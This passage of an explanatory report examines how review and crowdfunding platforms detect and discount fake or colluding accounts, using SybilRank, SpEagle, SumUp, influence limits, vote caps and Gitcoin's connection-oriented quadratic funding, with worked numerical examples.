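Cao and colleagues reply that SybilRank works as long as fake accounts have few links to honest users, even if the fakes aren't tightly connected to one another. That addresses the finding that most fakes had no fake friends, but not the 9.8 million outside links. Only 26% of friend requests from fakes on Renren succeeded, compared with 79% for ordinary users, but the fakes sent so many that they still made plenty of friends. Fakes probably had far fewer links to honest users on Tuenti when Cao and colleagues tested SybilRank there.

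The connection between fake and real accounts may not have stayed narrow. *Íntegro* (Boshmaf and colleagues, 2015) argues that attackers can befriend large numbers of real users with simple social tricks, and adds a prediction of which users are likely to fall for them. Boshmaf (2016) reports that in a later trial on Tuenti, this approach had up to ten times the precision of SybilRank. Since precision can't exceed 100%, SybilRank's must have been at most about 10% in that part of the ranking, far below the 90% in the earlier trial.

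Yang and colleagues built a detector for Renren that relied on behaviour instead. It checked how often an account sent friend requests, how many were accepted and whether the account's friends knew one another. On 1,000 fake and 1,000 ordinary accounts, simple limits on these three measures caught 98.7% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 0.5% of the ordinary users. But neither this detector nor a trust network would be much use against the recruited reviewers on Amazon, who are real people with real friends and can be detected only through the products they have in common.

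## Removing, down-weighting and capping suspect votes

A burst, a returned endorsement or an overlapping voting history is weak evidence by itself, but a platform can combine these signs to estimate how likely an account is to belong to a campaign. It can then delete the account's vote, give it less weight, cap the total influence of the rater or group behind it, or withhold the score while someone investigates. A correction applied to the wrong votes can distort a score more than the planted votes did.

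### Combining signs by their odds

The standard way to combine evidence is Bayes' rule, which is easiest to apply to odds. If 1% of accounts belong to campaigns, the odds that a random account belongs to one are 1 to 99. Each sign has a likelihood ratio, which is the share of campaign accounts that show it divided by the share of honest accounts that show it. If the signs are independent, an analyst can multiply the starting odds by all the ratios to get the updated odds.

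Suppose an account took part in a burst (ratio 5), has unusually high reciprocity (ratio 4) and belongs to a cluster in a co-action network (ratio 10). The odds become 5 × 4 × 10 to 99, or about 2 to 1, which is a probability of 67%.

This calculation assumes that the signs are independent among campaign accounts and among honest ones. Suppose 50% of campaign accounts and 10% of honest accounts take part in bursts, while 40% and 4% belong to clusters. If the signs were independent, 20% of campaign accounts and 0.4% of honest accounts would show both, a ratio of 50. But a platform might define a cluster as a group of accounts that rated the same items in the same busy week. Every account in a cluster would then also have taken part in a burst, so 40% of campaign accounts and 4% of honest ones would show both signs. The ratio would be 10, the same as for cluster membership alone, because the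 burst adds no information. The correct odds that the account belongs to the campaign are then 4 × 10 to 99, a probability of 29%, so the account is more likely to be honest than not.

Signs of manipulation often overlap. *NetSpam* (2017), a method for finding fake reviews, uses both posting during a burst of reviews and posting soon after an item's release as signs. An honest fan who reviews an album the night it comes out shows both signs for the same reason.

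The estimate depends just as much on the starting odds. In the running example, 40 of the 240 raters are planted, so the starting odds are 1 to 5. A rater who shows the same three signs would then have a 98% chance of being planted if the signs are independent, or 89% if the burst adds nothing to the other two. A platform seldom knows what share of an item's raters are planted, so its estimates can be far off even when its likelihood ratios are right.

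### How SpEagle joins behaviour and network

In *Collective Opinion Spam Detection*, Rayana and Akoglu (2015) observed that earlier methods had used clues from language, behaviour and networks successfully but separately. Their method, SpEagle, combines these clues. It extends FraudEagle, a method for finding fraudsters from the network of reviewers and products, which was introduced in *Opinion Fraud Detection in Online Reviews by Network Effects*.

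FraudEagle passes messages along the links between reviewers and products, much like the belief propagation that Fei and colleagues used on shared bursts. According to *Detection of opinion spam based on anomalous rating deviation* (2016), it starts from assumed probabilities, such as the chance that an honest reviewer will give a good product a bad review. For example, an analyst might assume that honest reviewers praise 90% of good products and 10% of bad ones, and that spammers praise 20% of good products and 80% of bad ones. If a product is 80% likely to be bad, an honest reviewer would praise it with probability 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, and a spammer with probability 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68. Praise for this product therefore multiplies the odds that the reviewer is a spammer by about 2.6. Each rating also changes the estimate of the product's quality, but it counts for less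 if the reviewer is probably a spammer.

SpEagle adds evidence from the text, timing and ratings of the reviews, so reviewers can start with different odds of being spammers. If a reviewer's own behaviour suggests a 20% chance of being a spammer, the praise above raises it to 40%, whereas it raises a 2% chance to 5%. A platform can also add labels for a few accounts whose status it already knows.

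But belief propagation can count the same evidence twice. A suspicious reviewer makes a product look worse, which makes others who praised it look suspicious, which makes other products that they and the first reviewer praised look worse. The original suspicion can then return to the first reviewer as if it were new evidence. SpEagle's scores are therefore safer to use for ranking suspects than as literal probabilities.

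Rayana and Akoglu reported that SpEagle outperformed the methods they compared it with, and *Opinion Spam Detection* (2022) describes its improvement over FraudEagle as significant. *ColluEagle* (2019) reported better results than SpEagle or FraudEagle on colluding reviewers. The SpEagle tests used labels from the review site Yelp, whose software classifies reviews as "Recommended" or "Not Recommended". In *Reviews in Motion* (2022), Amos, Maio and colleagues warn against treating these labels as ground truth. They compared Yelp's classifications of reviews of 201 businesses in 2012 and 2020. Among reviews present at both dates, 41.3% of those not recommended in 2012 had become recommended by 2020, and 3.9% had moved the other way. A detector that disagreed with Yelp in 2012 may therefore often have been right. Yelp also considers how useful a review is, so a review it doesn't recommend isn't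 necessarily fake.

### Deleting votes above a threshold

The simplest use of a suspicion score is to delete every vote that scores above a threshold. The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If deleting an honest vote does as much harm as keeping a planted one, the platform should delete votes that are more than 50% likely to be planted. *Detection of opinion spam based on anomalous rating deviation* argues that false positives probably do a review site more harm than false negatives, because honest reviewers take offence and complain publicly. If a false positive does nine times as much harm, the threshold rises to 90%, and the platform keeps a vote that is 67% likely to be planted.

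In the running example, 200 honest ratings average 3.0, and 40 planted fives raise the mean to 3.33. Suppose a detector removes 80% of the planted votes and a random 5% of the honest ones. The 190 remaining honest votes average about 3.0, and the eight remaining planted fives raise the mean to 610/198, or about 3.08.

But false flags are seldom random. Suppose the detector instead flags an enthusiastic community that cast all 20 of the honest fives. The remaining 180 honest votes total 500 stars, so with the eight planted fives the mean is 540/188, or 2.87. That is 0.13 below the true value, whereas random mistakes left the score 0.08 above it.

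A short formula gives the bias from removing honest votes. Let *m* be the mean of all honest votes, *q* the share of them that the platform removes, *f* the mean of the removed votes and *r* the mean of the honest votes that remain. The overall honest mean is a weighted average of the two parts:

*m* = *qf* + (1 − *q*)*r*

Solving for *r* and subtracting *m* gives

*r* − *m* = *q*/(1 − *q*) × (*m* − *f*)

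If the platform removes honest votes at random, *f* is close to *m* and the bias is close to zero. If it removes 20 fives from 200 honest votes, *q* is 0.1 and *f* is 5, so the bias is 0.111 × (3 − 5), or −0.22. Collecting more votes does not reduce this bias if the platform keeps removing the same share of honest votes with the same mean.

The honest votes alone would therefore average 2.78, and the eight planted fives that the detector missed raise the mean to 2.87. If the detector had caught all 40, the score would have been further from the truth. If the detector catches every planted vote but also removes a community that gave 20 fives and 20 fours, *q* is 0.2 and *f* is 4.5, so the mean falls to 2.63, which is slightly further from the truth than if all the planted votes had been left in place.

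Yelp leaves reviews that it doesn't recommend out of a business's average and displays them less prominently, but it can restore them later. Amos and colleagues point out that a business's rating could therefore jump from 3.5 to 4.5 stars without any new reviews. Their 11-month dataset contains 1,175 cases in which Yelp reclassified a review by someone who had written several. In 924 of these, all of the person's reviews were in the same class afterwards, which suggests that Yelp largely classifies authors rather than individual reviews. A mistake about one frequent customer can therefore affect several businesses. If those businesses' other customers are like that person, the mistakes are less likely to cancel out.

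Platforms can also delete reviews as a punishment. In January 2025, Google gave the UK's Competition and Markets Authority undertakings about fake reviews. According to ICPEN, an international network of consumer protection authorities, businesses that repeatedly boost their ratings with fake reviews will lose all their reviews for at least six months. The rule may deter sellers, but it also removes honest customers' reviews. Linklaters' *Fake reviews* notes that Google must also set thresholds for removing reviews and regularly re-examine those thresholds, which gives it a chance to correct any that affect too many honest people.

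### Weighting votes by the probability that they are honest

A platform can weight each vote by the probability that it is honest instead of choosing a threshold. Suppose the 40 planted accounts and the 20 enthusiasts look identical, and the detector correctly gives each of the 60 a two-thirds chance of being planted. Each vote then counts for one third, so the 60 fives count as 20. Together with the other 180 honest votes, they give a mean of exactly 3.0. The weighted number of fives is correct even though the platform still can't tell which of the 60 are honest.

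The result is exact only because the honest suspects gave the same rating as the planted accounts. If the 20 honest suspects had given three stars, and the other 180 honest raters averaged 3.0, part of the campaign's influence would remain. The table compares the methods in both cases and in a third, where the attacker uses 80 accounts and the platform does not update the weights. The cap counts the whole suspect group as ten votes at the group's average rating. The honest raters' mean rating is 3.00 in all three cases.

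| Treatment of the suspect group | 40 planted, honest suspects gave five | 40 planted, honest suspects gave three | 80 planted, honest suspects gave five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count every vote | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.57 |
| Delete the group | 2.78 | 3.00 | 2.78 |
| Weight each vote by one third | 3.00 | 3.13 | 3.13 |
| Cap the group at ten votes | 2.89 | 3.07 | 2.89 |

Deleting a suspect group's votes works best when its honest members have ordinary opinions of the item, and worst when they love it, as is typical in fan communities. Down-weighting the votes is better in that case, but an attacker can offset a lower weight by adding accounts.

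Weighting also depends on accurate probabilities. Suppose a suspect group contains the 20 enthusiasts and only eight planted accounts, so each account has a 29% chance of being planted. The correct weight of 0.71 would again give a mean of 3.0. If the analyst counted the burst and the cluster as separate evidence and estimated that chance at 67%, each vote would get a weight of only 0.33, and the mean would fall to 2.89. Counting every vote in full would give 3.08, so the overconfident weights distort the mean more than the eight planted votes would.

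### Capping a rater's or group's influence

A cap limits how far a rater or group can move a score, regardless of how likely they are to be honest. In the table, doubling the number of planted accounts did not change the capped score because the group still counted as ten votes. The correlation discounts in the next section reduce a group's weight according to how connected or similar its members are, but a cap can also apply to everyone the platform has little reason to trust.

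*Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2022) describes how Tournesol, a site where volunteers compare YouTube videos to decide which to recommend, limits the extra voting weight given to users it doesn't fully trust. Users earn trust, up to a maximum of 1, by confirming an email address from an organisation that doesn't hand out addresses freely, or by getting others to vouch for them. Untrusted users can also vote, but on any one video, the combined weight that they and partly trusted users receive beyond their trust cannot exceed 2 plus a tenth of the trusted raters' total trust.

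If the running example's 200 honest raters were all fully trusted, the limit would be 22 votes. Untrusted accounts would then count as 22 votes in total, whether there were 40 of them or 4,000. In an ordinary weighted mean, 22 planted fives would raise the score from 3.0 to 3.20. Honest newcomers can lose influence because they share this limit with fake accounts. If 40 newcomers were the only untrusted raters, they would have 22 votes between them, but adding 4,000 fake accounts would reduce their combined share to about a fifth of one vote.

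The vouching system needs a limit too, since one trusted person could vouch for thousands of fake accounts. Hoang and colleagues prove that, with Tournesol's settings, one user's vouches can add at most four times that user's own trust to the system, however many accounts the user vouches for. The guarantee assumes that trusted email addresses are hard to fake, and it doesn't prevent someone from recruiting many trusted users.

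Capping the weight of suspect votes is not enough alone when nobody else has rated the item. If all the votes are planted fives, their weighted mean is 5, however small their weights. *Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) therefore defines a property called Lipschitz resilience, which a voting rule has if removing any one voter changes each score by at most a fixed amount *L*. A group of *F* malicious voters can then move a score by at most *F* × *L*. The paper proves that neither the mean nor the median has this property.

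They achieve it by adding a pull towards a neutral value. If *z* is the score and *x<sub>i</sub>* is rater *i*'s vote, both measured from the neutral value, their regularised median is the *z* that minimises

*z*²/(2*L*) + Σ |*z* − *x<sub>i</sub>*|

The second term alone would give the ordinary median. The first term grows as the score moves away from neutral, so it takes many votes to move the score far. Suppose neutral is three stars, *L* is 0.01 and an item's only ratings are 40 planted fives. Each vote pulls the score up with a force of 1, for a total of 40, and the first term pulls it back with a force of *z*/0.01. The two balance at *z* = 0.4, which gives a score of 3.4 instead of 5.

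Forty sincere fans of an obscure film would also raise it only to 3.4, so the rule that protects neglected items also delays recognition of good ones. Because the bound applies to each account rather than each person, an attacker with 400 accounts, each with a full vote, could raise the item to five stars. The platform therefore also needs something like Tournesol's limit on untrusted weight.

### Influence that raters have to earn

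In *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems*, Christiano (2016) compares the usual protections with cryptography before it had a formal theory. He writes that many systems rely on secret algorithms, avoid high stakes or use outside information to identify malicious users. He instead proposes a reputation system with a provable guarantee.

*Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (Resnick and Sami, 2008) describes an earlier system with a provable guarantee, the influence limiter, for services that recommend items to a particular user. Each time someone rates an item, the service records how far the rating changed its prediction for that user. If the user later rates the item, the service can calculate whether the earlier rating made the prediction better or worse. Raters gain credit for improving predictions and lose it for making them worse. On the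 next item, a rater can do no more damage than the credit earned so far plus a small starting allowance of *c*/*n*.

Suppose *c* is 1 and *n* is 1,000, and the service measures damage as an increase in squared error. A new rater can then do at most 0.001 of damage. The service gives a user a 50% chance of liking a film, and the new rater's praise would normally raise this to 90%. If the user disliked the film, the praise would have increased the squared error from 0.25 to 0.81, which is 0.56 of damage. The limiter therefore lets the praise raise the prediction by only about a tenth of a percentage point. If the user likes the film, the rater earns about 0.001 of credit, which roughly doubles the limit for the next film. In a series of similar films, the rater's praise would have its full effect after about eleven correct ratings.

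Since each account's total damage, minus its useful contributions, can't exceed *c*/*n*, an attacker with *n* accounts can do at most *c* damage. Resnick and Sami call this (*n*, *c*)-robustness. It holds however many raters are honest, provided the attacker has no more than *n* accounts. It covers only the immediate effect of each rating, not the harm if a false rating misleads the predictions made after later ratings arrive.

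The bound applies to the sum over all items, so a patient attacker can gain credit by accurately rating films that don't matter, then use it on one that does. The service's overall accuracy suffers little, but the attacker may still get a bad film recommended at the crucial moment. The method also needs a later rating from the person or group receiving the recommendation, to check whether the earlier raters were right. A public star average has no such rating unless the platform relies on a panel it trusts.

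Honest newcomers lose influence while they build a record of correct ratings. Resnick and Sami showed in 2007 that the information the limiter discards from each genuine rater grows no faster than log(*n*/*c*). Each correct rating roughly doubles a small allowance, so in the example, guarding against a million accounts instead of a thousand would require about ten more correct ratings.

In 2008 they proved that this cost is unavoidable. In the worst case, any (*n*, *c*)-robust system must discard an amount of information from each genuine rater that also grows in proportion to log(*n*/*c*). The proof uses attackers who rate at random. If 1,000 accounts guess whether a user will like each of ten films, with an even chance of being right each time, about one account will get all ten right by luck. A system that gave full influence to anyone with ten correct ratings would trust that account.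 To be equally safe against a million accounts, the system would have to wait for about 20 correct ratings, including from informed raters. Against an attacker with unlimited accounts, a robust system would have to discard all the information from genuine raters.

### SumUp's limit on votes through a trust graph

One way around that result is to use evidence other than ratings to limit the number of accounts that count. *Sybil-Resilient Online Content Voting* (Tran, Min and colleagues, 2009) presents SumUp, which, like SybilRank, uses a network of trust between users. SumUp limits how many votes can pass from any part of the network, whereas SybilRank ranks accounts.

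SumUp starts from a trusted user, the vote collector, and counts a vote only if it can find a path of trust links from the collector to the voter in which every link has spare capacity. Each counted vote uses one unit of capacity on every link along its path. If every link had a capacity of one, an attacker with ten links from honest users could get at most ten votes counted, however many fake accounts they created. But a collector with four links could then count no more than four votes, honest or fake.

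To solve this, SumUp gives more capacity to links near the collector. The collector hands out tickets, about as many as the votes expected, to the users it links to directly. Each user keeps one ticket and divides the rest among their links to users one step further away, and so on until the tickets run out. A link's capacity is one plus the number of tickets sent along it. Tran and colleagues call the users who receive tickets the vote envelope. Outside the envelope, every link has a capacity of one, so each attack edge there (a link from an honest user to the attacker) carries at most one planted vote.

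Suppose only five attack edges outside the envelope connect the 40 planted accounts in the running example to the honest network. SumUp then counts at most five of the planted votes, each a rating of 5. If all five count, along with a representative 90% of the 200 honest votes, the mean is 565/185, or 3.05.

The guarantee of about one vote per attack edge is probabilistic. It assumes that:

- the collector is honest;
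- attack edges are few and randomly placed;
- the network is well connected throughout (an expander graph, in mathematical terms);
- only a small share of users vote on any one item.

With 200 tickets and 100 attack edges in a network of 446,000 users, the chance that any attack edge falls inside the envelope is less than 100 × 200/446,000, or 4.5%.

Tran and colleagues tested SumUp on networks from YouTube and Flickr and on an artificial network, adding 100 attack edges to each. The attacker got about one vote per attack edge, and SumUp counted more than 90% of honest votes when fewer than 1% of honest users voted. SybilLimit, an earlier method that accepts or rejects accounts rather than votes, let through about 30 fake accounts per attack edge on the YouTube network.

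One simulation of SumUp covered a very unlucky case, in which one of the collector's four links led straight to the attacker. On the first item, 400 honest users voted and the attacker cast 800 planted votes. Without reports, an attacker can keep using every attack edge on every new item, so SumUp lets the collector report bad votes. It then penalises every link on the path to a reported voter, because penalising only the account would be pointless if the attacker can open another. After one round of reports the attacker was down to 97 votes, and after 12 rounds SumUp had removed 90% of the attack edges. But honest users can lose a link, and occasionally all their voting power, because of an attacker further along the path, so SumUp slowly restores removed links.

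Tran and colleagues tested SumUp on real votes from Digg, a site that put popular news articles on its front page. Using Digg's founder as the collector, they looked for popular articles on which SumUp counted unusually few votes, and found about 800 on which it counted less than half. In a random sample of 30 of these, 15 showed no obvious sign of an attack. The most common sign in the other 15, found in ten articles, was that a large share of the voters had registered on the day the article was submitted. This is limited confirmation that SumUp detected attacks, because new accounts have had little time to acquire links, and SumUp would fail to count their votes whether they were honest or not.

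SumUp's cap also depends on links being hard to get. The fake accounts on Renren had so many links to real users that a cap of one vote per link would hardly have limited their votes. SumUp can ignore all but three of each account's incoming links, but it would still count the vote of every fake account that had its own real friend. An ordinary user with three trust links also has a reason to open two extra accounts, because the three links can carry three votes.

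### Withholding the result for review

A platform that doubts its detector can pause a score instead of correcting it. A needless pause usually does less harm than wrongly deleting votes, so weaker evidence can justify one. If a needless pause does a fifth as much harm as leaving a campaign in place, pausing is justified when the probability of manipulation is above 0.2/1.2, or about 17%, so a 29% probability is enough. During the pause, staff can look for evidence that the detector lacks, or the platform can ask a random sample of raters to judge the item.

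The book site Goodreads uses a form of this, but it pauses new votes instead of hiding the existing score. Publishers Weekly's *Goodreads Asks Users to Help Combat Review Bombing* reported in October 2023 that the site could now temporarily stop ratings and reviews of a book during unusual activity. Goodreads' *Rating and Review Guidelines* say the site "might" do this if it detects unusual behaviour. Goodreads stopped ratings of J.D. Vance's memoir *Hillbilly Elegy* after Donald Trump chose him as his running mate, according to 404 Media's *Dunking on J.D. Vance’s ‘Hillbilly Elegy’ Is ‘Unusual Behavior,’ Goodreads Says*. The pause also blocked ratings from people who had just read the book because its author was in the news.

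A pause on new votes doesn't undo those already cast. If 30 of the 40 planted fives in the running example arrived before the pause, the page would go on showing 3.26. The platform could show the last score from before the unusual activity, but a new item may not have one. Google has undertaken to the British regulator to switch off new reviews for a business found to have boosted its rating and to put a warning on its profile, so readers at least know that the score is in doubt.

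Small attacks may never trigger a pause. Jane Friedman, a publishing industry veteran, welcomed the Goodreads measure in a December 2023 story published by KETR (2023), but said it would mostly protect popular writers, because the "low-level review bombing" that other authors face is too small to detect. Someone could also trigger a pause deliberately, by ordering an obvious burst of votes for or against a rival's book to keep it from collecting ratings in its first week. In a grant round with a fixed closing date, even a short pause could determine who gets the money.

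## Counting connected people as fewer votes

A *correlation discount* counts a group of connected or similarly behaving raters as fewer people than it contains, because people who make the same mistakes add less information than people who make different ones. A platform can apply it without estimating who is dishonest, which it would have to do to delete votes or weight them by suspicion. Ohlhaver, Weyl and Buterin (2022), in *Decentralized Society*, propose giving less weight to voters who share affiliations. They argue that such a group is more likely to consist of fake accounts and that its members, even if real, are more likely to share an error or a bias.

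### How many independent raters a crowd is worth

If *n* raters make independent errors with a standard deviation of *s*, the variance of their average is *s*²/*n*. If their errors have an average correlation of *c*, each pair of raters adds to the variance, which becomes (*s*²/*n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*c*). The crowd is then only as accurate as a smaller number of independent raters:

effective number = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*c*)

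With 100 raters and a correlation of 0.1, this is 100/10.9, or about 9. A thousand raters with the same correlation would count as only 9.9 independent raters, and no number of them would count as more than 1/*c*, or 10. In the running example, the chance error of the 200 honest ratings would rise from about 0.08 stars to about 0.35 if the raters' errors had a correlation of 0.1.

The formula uses the correlation between raters' errors, not the correlation between their ratings. Suppose the quality of films varies with a standard deviation of one star, and raters make independent errors with a standard deviation of half a star. Any two raters' scores will correlate at 1/(1 + 0.25), or 0.8, because both can tell good films from bad ones. An analyst who used 0.8 as *c* would count 100 raters as 1.25, although their errors are independent and they should count as 100. To separate shared error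 from shared knowledge, the analyst needs evidence from outside the ratings, such as whether a praised appliance later broke down.

Even people who share errors may deserve more weight than strangers. Suppose ten specialists with the same training typically err by half a star, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. They count as only 1.8 independent specialists, but their average typically misses by 0.37 stars. The average of ten unconnected amateurs who typically err by 1.5 stars would miss by 0.47. A discount based only on connections would give the amateurs more weight.

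### Quadratic funding

Much of the practical work on correlation discounts concerns quadratic funding, which Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl introduced in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (2018). People donate to projects, and a sponsor adds matching money. If donor *i* gives *c<sub>i</sub>*, the project's total is

(Σ √*c<sub>i</sub>*)²

If a hundred accounts give $1 each, the total is 100², or $10,000. If one donor gives $100, the total is (√100)², or $100. The donors spend $100 in both cases, so the match before scaling is $9,900 in the first and nothing in the second. The sponsor's pool is usually too small to pay every match in full, so organisers scale down all the matches in proportion, and an inflated match for one project takes money from the others.

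The formula is well justified if donors are selfish and independent. A donor gives until another dollar no longer brings them a dollar of personal benefit. At that point, an extra dollar from donor *i* raises the project's total by Σ√*c<sub>j</sub>*/√*c<sub>i</sub>*, so the donor stops when each dollar of project funding is worth √*c<sub>i</sub>*/Σ√*c<sub>j</sub>* to them. These fractions add up to one across all donors. The last dollar of funding is therefore worth exactly a dollar to the donors together, which means the project receives the best amount of funding.

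Miller, Weyl and Kanich (2025), in *Fair Decisions through Plurality*, prove that this result fails when donors care about one another. Suppose a project's only donors are two friends who each value the other's benefit as much as their own. Each benefit is then counted twice, so the fractions add up to one when the last dollar of funding is worth only 50 cents. The project gets too much money even though nobody has cheated.

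*A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* calls collusion and fraud the central vulnerabilities of quadratic funding. It recommends auditing small groups that give large amounts, with penalties much larger than the fraud. An audit can expose a fraudster, but it would find nothing in the case of the two friends.

### Discounting pairs of donors

The match can also be written as a sum over pairs, in which donors *i* and *j* together generate 2√(*c<sub>i</sub>c<sub>j</sub>*). Buterin used this in *Pairwise coordination subsidies* to reduce the match for pairs who fund the same things. He multiplied each pair's contribution by

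*k<sub>ij</sub>* = *M*/(*M* + *T<sub>ij</sub>*)

where *T<sub>ij</sub>* is the sum of √(*c<sub>i</sub>c<sub>j</sub>*) over all the projects in the round, and *M* is a setting that the organisers choose. The more money two people put into the same projects, the smaller *k* becomes.

Suppose Priya, Ruth and Sam each give $4 to a playground. Priya and Ruth work at the same firm and each also give $4 to its open workshop. Ruth and Sam sing in the same choir and each also give $4 to it. Three strangers each give $4 to a library and nothing else. Under plain quadratic funding, the playground and the library would each receive (2 + 2 + 2)², or $36, of which $24 is the match.

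If *M* is $4, each pair of library donors has a *T* of 4 and a *k* of one half. The three pairs generate $4 each instead of $8, so the library's match is $12. Priya and Sam also generate $4 for the playground. But Priya and Ruth have a *T* of 8, as do Ruth and Sam, so those two pairs generate only $2.67 each. The playground's match is $9.33.

No pair can generate a match of more than 2*M* in the whole round, which is $8 here. Two people who each put $10,000 into a sham project would get a match of $20,000 under the plain formula but less than $8 with the discount. The discount reduces the match much less when the money comes from many small accounts. The hundred accounts that gave $1 each would have a *k* of 0.8, so their match would fall only from $9,900 to $7,920.

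### Treating a group as one donor

Ohlhaver and colleagues describe another correction, cluster match, which adds up the donations from each group before taking the square root. If a donor belongs to *T<sub>i</sub>* groups, the formula divides the donation equally among them:

match = (Σ<sub>*g*</sub> √(Σ<sub>*i* in *g*</sub> *c<sub>i</sub>*/*T<sub>i</sub>*))² − Σ *c<sub>i</sub>*

The reasoning is that people who coordinate perfectly act as one donor. If the organisers know about the firm and the choir, Ruth's $4 counts as $2 in each, so each group has given $6 to the playground. The match is (√6 + √6)² − 12, or $12. The three library donors are each a group of one, so their project keeps its full $24.

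However, anyone who belongs to two groups can generate a match alone, which is impossible under plain quadratic funding. If Ruth were the playground's only donor, each group would have given $2, and the match would be (√2 + √2)² − 4, or $4.

Connection-oriented quadratic funding (CO-QF), also known as connection-oriented cluster matching, removes this flaw. For every two groups *g* and *h*, it counts only the donors who belong to one group but not the other:

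match = Σ<sub>*g*≠*h*</sub> √(*S<sub>gh</sub>* × *S<sub>hg</sub>*)

Here *S<sub>gh</sub>* is the sum of *w<sub>ig</sub>c<sub>i</sub>* over the donors who are in *g* but not in *h*, and *w<sub>ig</sub>* is the weight of donor *i*'s membership in *g*. Each donor's weights add up to one. The formula counts each pair of groups twice, once in each order.

For the playground, only Priya counts for the firm and only Sam counts for the choir, so the match is 2 × √(4 × 4), or $8. The playground still receives Ruth's $4, but it is not matched because she belongs to both groups.

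Miller and colleagues had first tried a stricter version. It kept donors like Ruth, but took an extra square root of any donation from someone with a link to the opposing group. In this example, the playground's match would have been $6. They proved that if every member of a group gave *x*, the match would grow no faster than √*x*. In practice, the groups overlapped so much that the extra square root applied to every donation, and projects received nearly equal amounts. People at Gitcoin, a crowdfunding platform using the method, worried that it no longer favoured good projects. The current version drops the guarantee to allow larger differences between projects.

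### Inferring groups from donations

Organisers seldom know which groups their donors belong to. Gitcoin, which funds open-source software and other public goods, first tried to group donors using public blockchain records of event attendance and memberships, but only about 20% of its donors had such records. It then tried grouping people who had donated to exactly the same set of projects.

The version that Miller and colleagues eventually adopted treats the donors to each project as a group. A donor's weight in the group is the share of their total donations that went to that project. Priya gave half her money to the playground and half to the workshop, so her weight is one half in each group. When the formula compares the workshop's donors with the choir's, Priya and Sam each count for $2, and the playground's match is 2 × √(2 × 2), or $4.

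The library's match falls to zero because its donors belong only to the library's own group. When the formula compares that group with any other, it ignores people who belong to both, so the other side contains only people who gave nothing to the library, and the product is always zero.

| Method | Playground's match | Library's match |
|---|---|---|
| Plain quadratic funding | $24 | $24 |
| Pairwise discount, *M* = $4 | $9.33 | $12 |
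| Cluster match, groups known | $12 | $24 |
| CO-QF, groups known | $8 | $24 |
| CO-QF, groups inferred from donations | $4 | $0 |

CO-QF gives the three strangers' project three times as much as the playground when its information about groups is accurate, but nothing when it infers the groups from donations, because the donations don't show that the strangers are independent of one another. Gitcoin's working code is more elaborate than the published formula. According to Gitcoin's *GG20 Program Round Matching Results*, an upgrade also takes account of indirect connections, and Joel Miller, the method's co-designer, says there that people who donate to a single project get "less sway", not none.

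### The Gitcoin rounds

Gitcoin introduced CO-QF in late 2023. Miller and colleagues count 38 funding rounds since then, which distributed about $4.5 million. Round managers could choose plain quadratic funding, CO-QF or a weighted average of the two. They chose CO-QF or the average in 32 rounds, which distributed about $4 million. Gitcoin's *Leveling the Field* (2024) gives a higher figure of $5.5 million by October 2024 but does not explain the calculation.

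The discount moved a lot of money. *GG22 Retrospective*, a report on a round with 17 projects and a $25,000 pool, compares what projects received with what they would have received under the plain formula.

| Project | Plain quadratic funding | CO-QF |
|---|---|---|
| Open Source Observer | $872 | $2,447 |
| Karma GAP | $993 | $2,060 |
| Giveth | $4,110 | $2,078 |
| VoiceDeck | $5,000 | $3,138 |
| Allo Hacker Abode | $1,723 | $612 |

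The retrospective gives both amounts for ten projects, including the five in the table. The discount gave seven of them about $5,900 more in total, or 24% of the pool. The organisers attribute the losses of Giveth and VoiceDeck to wallets that had donated to just one project. They call the new distribution fairer, but the comparison doesn't show which projects deserved the money.

In the much larger GG20 round, which had a $1 million pool for open-source software, Gitcoin reported that CO-QF tended to move money from the top projects to smaller ones, an effect it called unintended. WalletX had the most donors and donations in its category but came second in matching funds. When users complained that results no longer followed popularity, Miller replied that Gitcoin could tune the method and that there was no single right balance between rewarding popularity, resisting fake accounts and favouring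 diverse support.

To find out whether the discount improved decisions, Miller and colleagues interviewed eight volunteer round managers. In response to open questions, six said plain quadratic funding favoured the most popular projects too much. All eight thought CO-QF distributed money better, and five said it gave a clearer picture of what would benefit the community. But four worried that it gave people less reason to take part, since a new donor no longer reliably increased a project's match. The managers were not Gitcoin staff, which reduced one source of bias, but the interviewers had designed CO-QF, and one had worked part-time for Gitcoin.

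Miller and colleagues also simulated 25 donors in five groups who cared about one another to varying degrees. CO-QF produced at least as much total benefit as plain quadratic funding at every level of concern they tested, even when the groups did not match the donors' real loyalties. The simulation had one project and an unlimited pool, whereas Gitcoin's projects compete for a fixed pool.

Later evidence comes mostly from organisers' reports on individual rounds. *Leveling the Field* reports an improvement of about 50% in funding allocations without saying how Gitcoin measured it. Its clearest example is a project whose 207 donor wallets were created at about the same time, gave similar amounts and supported no other project. The discount would sharply cut that project's match, as it should if one person owned the wallets. But the article adds that even real donors with this pattern would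 be "misaligned with the larger community", and that reasoning would justify discounting newcomers as well as fake donors.

Large unexplained differences in matching continued in 2025. In the discussion of Gitcoin's *GG23 OSS Program Quadratic Funding Results* (2025), a participant cited the results of two projects. ABI Ninja raised $79.68 from 41 people and received a match of $5,298, while SuperUI raised $250.45 from 79 people and received $356. The discount may not account for the whole gap, because Gitcoin also excludes wallets that a separate model flags as likely to be fake.

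The eligibility checks can matter more than the discount. In the October 2025 round, the project Recon raised the fifth-largest amount but came 28th in matching funds. According to *GG24 OSS Quadratic Funding Results* (2025), only nine of its donations, worth about $150, had passed the checks. Four of those nine came from people who supported no other project, so the discount reduced their effect further. The organisers also searched by hand for fake donors who had passed the checks, and found that excluding them made no practical difference once the discount was applied. This is encouraging, but it covers only the fake donors they could identify.

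### Does the discount penalise closeness?

All these rules can reduce the influence of people who agree for good reasons. One round manager interviewed by Miller and colleagues said that donors "start getting penalized" when they have watched the same projects deliver and independently decided to support them. A participant in the discussion of *Pairwise coordination subsidies* raised the case of people who support every climate project.

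Buterin conceded that his rule works against genuinely strong preferences more than plain quadratic funding does. But he argued that close-knit groups already have ways to cooperate, such as social pressure, and therefore need less subsidy. These groups can still attract matching money, but less than independent donors would. Miller, Weyl and Erichsen (2023), in *Designing Pluralistic Mechanisms for Quadratic Funding*, add that natural cooperation and planned collusion look the same mathematically. Gitcoin gives the example of employees whose company tells them all to support its project, and says the discount is meant to remove the excess benefit of such coordination without banning it.

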